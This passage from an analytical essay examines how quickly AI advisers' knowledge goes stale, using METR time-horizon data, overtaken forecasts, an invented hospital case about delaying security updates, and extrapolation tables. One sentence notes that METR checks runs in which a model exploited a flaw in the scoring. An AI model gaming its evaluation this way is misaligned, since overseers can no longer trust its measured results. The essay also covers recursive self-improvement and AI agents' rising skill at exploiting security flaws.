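The systems described earlier often misread search results. But even a model that found every relevant page and read every date correctly could learn only what somebody had already measured and published. If L is the delay in months between a change and the first page about it that a search can find, a perfect search still leaves a figure too low by a factor of

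2^(L/d)

With a three-month publication delay, a figure is too low by a factor of 1.3 if the quantity doubles every seven months, 1.7 if it doubles every four and 2.8 if it doubles every two. To keep the error constant, publishers would have to shorten the delay in proportion to the doubling time.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows why it is hard to keep measurements current. For each model, METR's staff adjust the surrounding software on a small set of tasks, then run every task in the main set six times, for about 1,000 runs. They also check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. This takes at least one to two weeks. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week delay alone would leave the results only about 8% behind.

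The larger delay came because METR ran out of difficult tasks. On May 8, 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In mid-August, this was still the newest entry, and the page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a figure. The update with longer tasks came more than six months after the warning. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have tripled in that time.

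A current page can also contain old numbers. In August, the tracker's explanatory section still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR had changed the tasks in January and raised its estimate from 2 hours and 18 minutes to 3 hours and 34 minutes. A model that retrieved this section would get an outdated figure from an authoritative page with a recent date.

Surveys of the whole field take longer to produce. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. By October, its leaders had decided that the field was moving too fast for an annual report and issued an interim update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the beginning of the year.

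News coverage can give the wrong impression of AI progress. In late 2024, several major outlets reported that progress was slowing. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, which broke records on some of the hardest tests, but many mainstream news sites did not mention it for weeks, according to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. A search at the start of 2025 could have found more articles about the reported slowdown than about o3, which was evidence against it.

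Companies also have unreleased models. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that, by October 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times and that the evidence included three internal models better than any available to the public. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

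If exponential growth becomes twice as fast, the doubling time halves and an outdated figure's error factor is squared, so a figure that would have been too low by a factor of 3 is too low by a factor of 9. METR's estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure, and Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence, so outsiders can't fully check it.

### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

An adviser that can't find a current measurement might look for an expert forecast instead. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model measured at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year-end.

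In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On March 5, seven weeks after her forecast, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her predictions for software already felt "much too conservative". She thought the estimate was too noisy to take literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

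Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. The figure that followed in November was about a work week, well above her first forecast and well below her second. Someone who found either post in a search would have been misled, though in opposite directions. She had an excellent record as a forecaster, having placed third among 421 participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025.

### A careful adviser with an old premise

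The following case is an invented illustration, except for METR's figures. In October 2026, the manager of a small hospital's computers asks an AI adviser how soon to install security updates. Past updates have crashed the patient records system, so the manager would like to test each one for two weeks first. The adviser's knowledge ends in August 2025, when METR put the longest horizon at about 2.3 hours. It reasons as follows:

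1. An update reveals the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one.
2. Turning that comparison into a working attack takes a specialist about 20 hours.
3. Few criminals have the skill, and those who do prefer richer targets.
4. AI agents can't replace the specialist, because they fail half the time even on tasks of 2.3 hours.
5. It will therefore take at least a month before ordinary criminals can attack the hospital through the flaw, and two weeks of testing is safe.

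Each step follows from what the adviser knows, and the fourth was accurate in August 2025. By October 2026, agents could complete about half of the week-long tasks in METR's tests. They also work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an attack that takes a specialist 20 hours might be ready the same day. Suppose the hospital receives 12 updates a year and agents can exploit the flaws behind four of them. Testing each update for two weeks then leaves the hospital open to ordinary criminals for eight weeks a year.

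The real danger could be smaller, because hospital networks are messier than METR's tasks and AI companies try to stop criminals from using their models. But agents have been getting better at such work. Willison relays OpenAI's own results on ExploitGym, a security test: GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, up from its predecessor's 30.3%.

The adviser's logic is fine, so asking it to check that logic would not help. Searching might not have helped either, because METR's tracker in August would have suggested a limit of 16 hours, which is still below 20. To show the manager what to verify, the adviser could instead state the premise with its date: "This assumes that AI agents can't do 20-hour security tasks, which was true in August 2025."

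It could also estimate when the advice will stop being safe:

months until the advice fails = d × log₂(threshold / last known value)

Here the threshold is 20 hours and the last known horizon is 2.3 hours, so the horizon has to double about 3.1 times to reach it. With a doubling time of four months, the advice fails in late August 2026, before the manager asks. With seven months, the figure METR had published by August 2025, the advice holds until about June 2027. The calculation is only useful if the adviser has a recent doubling time, or tries several and notices that the answers differ.

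Nobody seems to have argued in print that rapid AI-driven change will undermine AI advisers in particular, and the closest argument is about human policymakers. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, writes that AI no longer has the "stable, well-understood limitations" it once had, and that many claims about what people can do and AI can't have quickly proved false. Regulators therefore have to deal with risks that nobody can observe yet but might soon be important, and they could act too late if they wait for solid evidence.

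The argument applies at least as strongly to a model, because its training text is full of such claims. But Karnofsky doesn't conclude that planning is hopeless. His first step is to recognize that the limits are unstable, and a developer could train a model to do the same when it gives advice.

### Extending the trend instead of repeating the last value

A model can correct for the age of its figure by multiplying it by 2^(A/d). Suppose its figure is the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. The table shows what the model would estimate for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, using each of METR's three doubling times from January. It also compares the estimates with a 40-hour work week.

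| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1 hour | 40 times too low |
| Double every 196 days | 7 hours | 5.6 times too low |
| Double every 131 days | 19 hours | 2.1 times too low |
| Double every 89 days | 76 hours | 1.9 times too high |

Any of these trends would have given a far better estimate than repeating the last value. But a model with a cutoff in early 2025 could have learned only the slowest one, because METR did not publish the other two until January 2026.

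People who extrapolate also tend to predict more accurately than they would by assuming no change. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, analyzed the survey in which Cotra came third. Its 421 participants predicted where various measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Last known value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
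| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

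In the first six rows, the forecast was closer to the result than the last known value was. In the last row, participants expected a surge of public concern that didn't come, so the last known value was closer.

The revenue forecast shows how an outdated starting point adds to an error in the growth rate. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the real total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest is because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, faster than most participants expected.

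Suppose we measure errors as ratios, so that an estimate of half the true value is as wrong as an estimate of twice the true value. Extending a trend is then more accurate than repeating the last known value whenever the quantity has doubled more than half as often as predicted. For example, an adviser that assumes a doubling time of four months gives a better estimate by extending the trend as long as the true doubling time is under eight months.

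If growth speeds up after the cutoff, the extrapolated figure will be too low, but still closer to the truth than the old one. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration of this kind in several measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR's data from Anthropic shows another possible acceleration around October 2025.

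A slowdown is more dangerous for this method. Suppose a horizon of 10 hours keeps doubling every four months for two months after the cutoff, then stops at 14 hours. A year after the cutoff, a model that repeats the old figure gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 1.4, while one that extends the trend gives 80 hours, which is too high by a factor of 5.7. A developer might therefore prefer an adviser that gives a range from the old value to the extrapolated one and checks whether its advice holds at both ends, which the hospital's two-week test does not.

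Extrapolation also fails when the measure being extrapolated is discontinued. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

### How much of a model's knowledge this affects

Faster progress in AI does not make most facts change faster. Facts about chemistry, geography and past events hardly change at all, and presidents and football coaches leave their jobs about as often as before.

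| Subject | Questions | Changes per fact per year | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | 700 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Office holders | 250 | 0.2 | 65 |
| Current AI systems | 50 | 1.5 | 45 |

With these invented figures, 111 answers are outdated, or 11%. If change in AI became twice as fast, the total would rise only to 115, because nearly all the answers about AI were already outdated. The overall error rate is therefore a poor warning sign. Someone who asks about AI would get almost no current answers, even though a user who asks mainly about history would notice nothing.

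If AI speeds up work in other fields, facts in those fields could also change faster. Software libraries and computer security may be among the first affected, because AI agents already do much of the work there. Laws may speed up less, because they depend on the schedules of parliaments and courts. None of the available measurements show that AI has begun to make facts in other fields change faster.

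Progress in AI may be slower than the charts suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can check the results, but agents do worse on messier work. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's own researchers found none of them useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work and that the gap is widening.

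OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports the first part of his argument. The company estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of real research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a week. A manager planning how many researchers to hire should rely on OpenAI's figures rather than METR's.

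A lower level of ability does not necessarily mean slower growth. If we fit METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which implies a doubling time of about five months. This estimate is very rough because each curve has only two points, and Naam finds much slower growth at a success rate of 80%. If five months is right, a year-old figure for real research work would be about five times too low, compared with eight times for a doubling time of four months.

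Fresher training data is the most encouraging development. If knowledge age shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, an outdated figure stays wrong by the same factor, and recently knowledge age has shrunk faster than that. When knowledge is 17 months old and the doubling time is seven months, a figure is too low by a factor of 5.4. With Claude Opus 5's knowledge age of five months and a doubling time of four months, the factor falls to 2.4, even though AI is improving faster.

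The knowledge age can't shrink indefinitely, though. If it stayed at five months while the doubling time fell to two months, the factor would rise to 5.7, slightly worse than in the first case.
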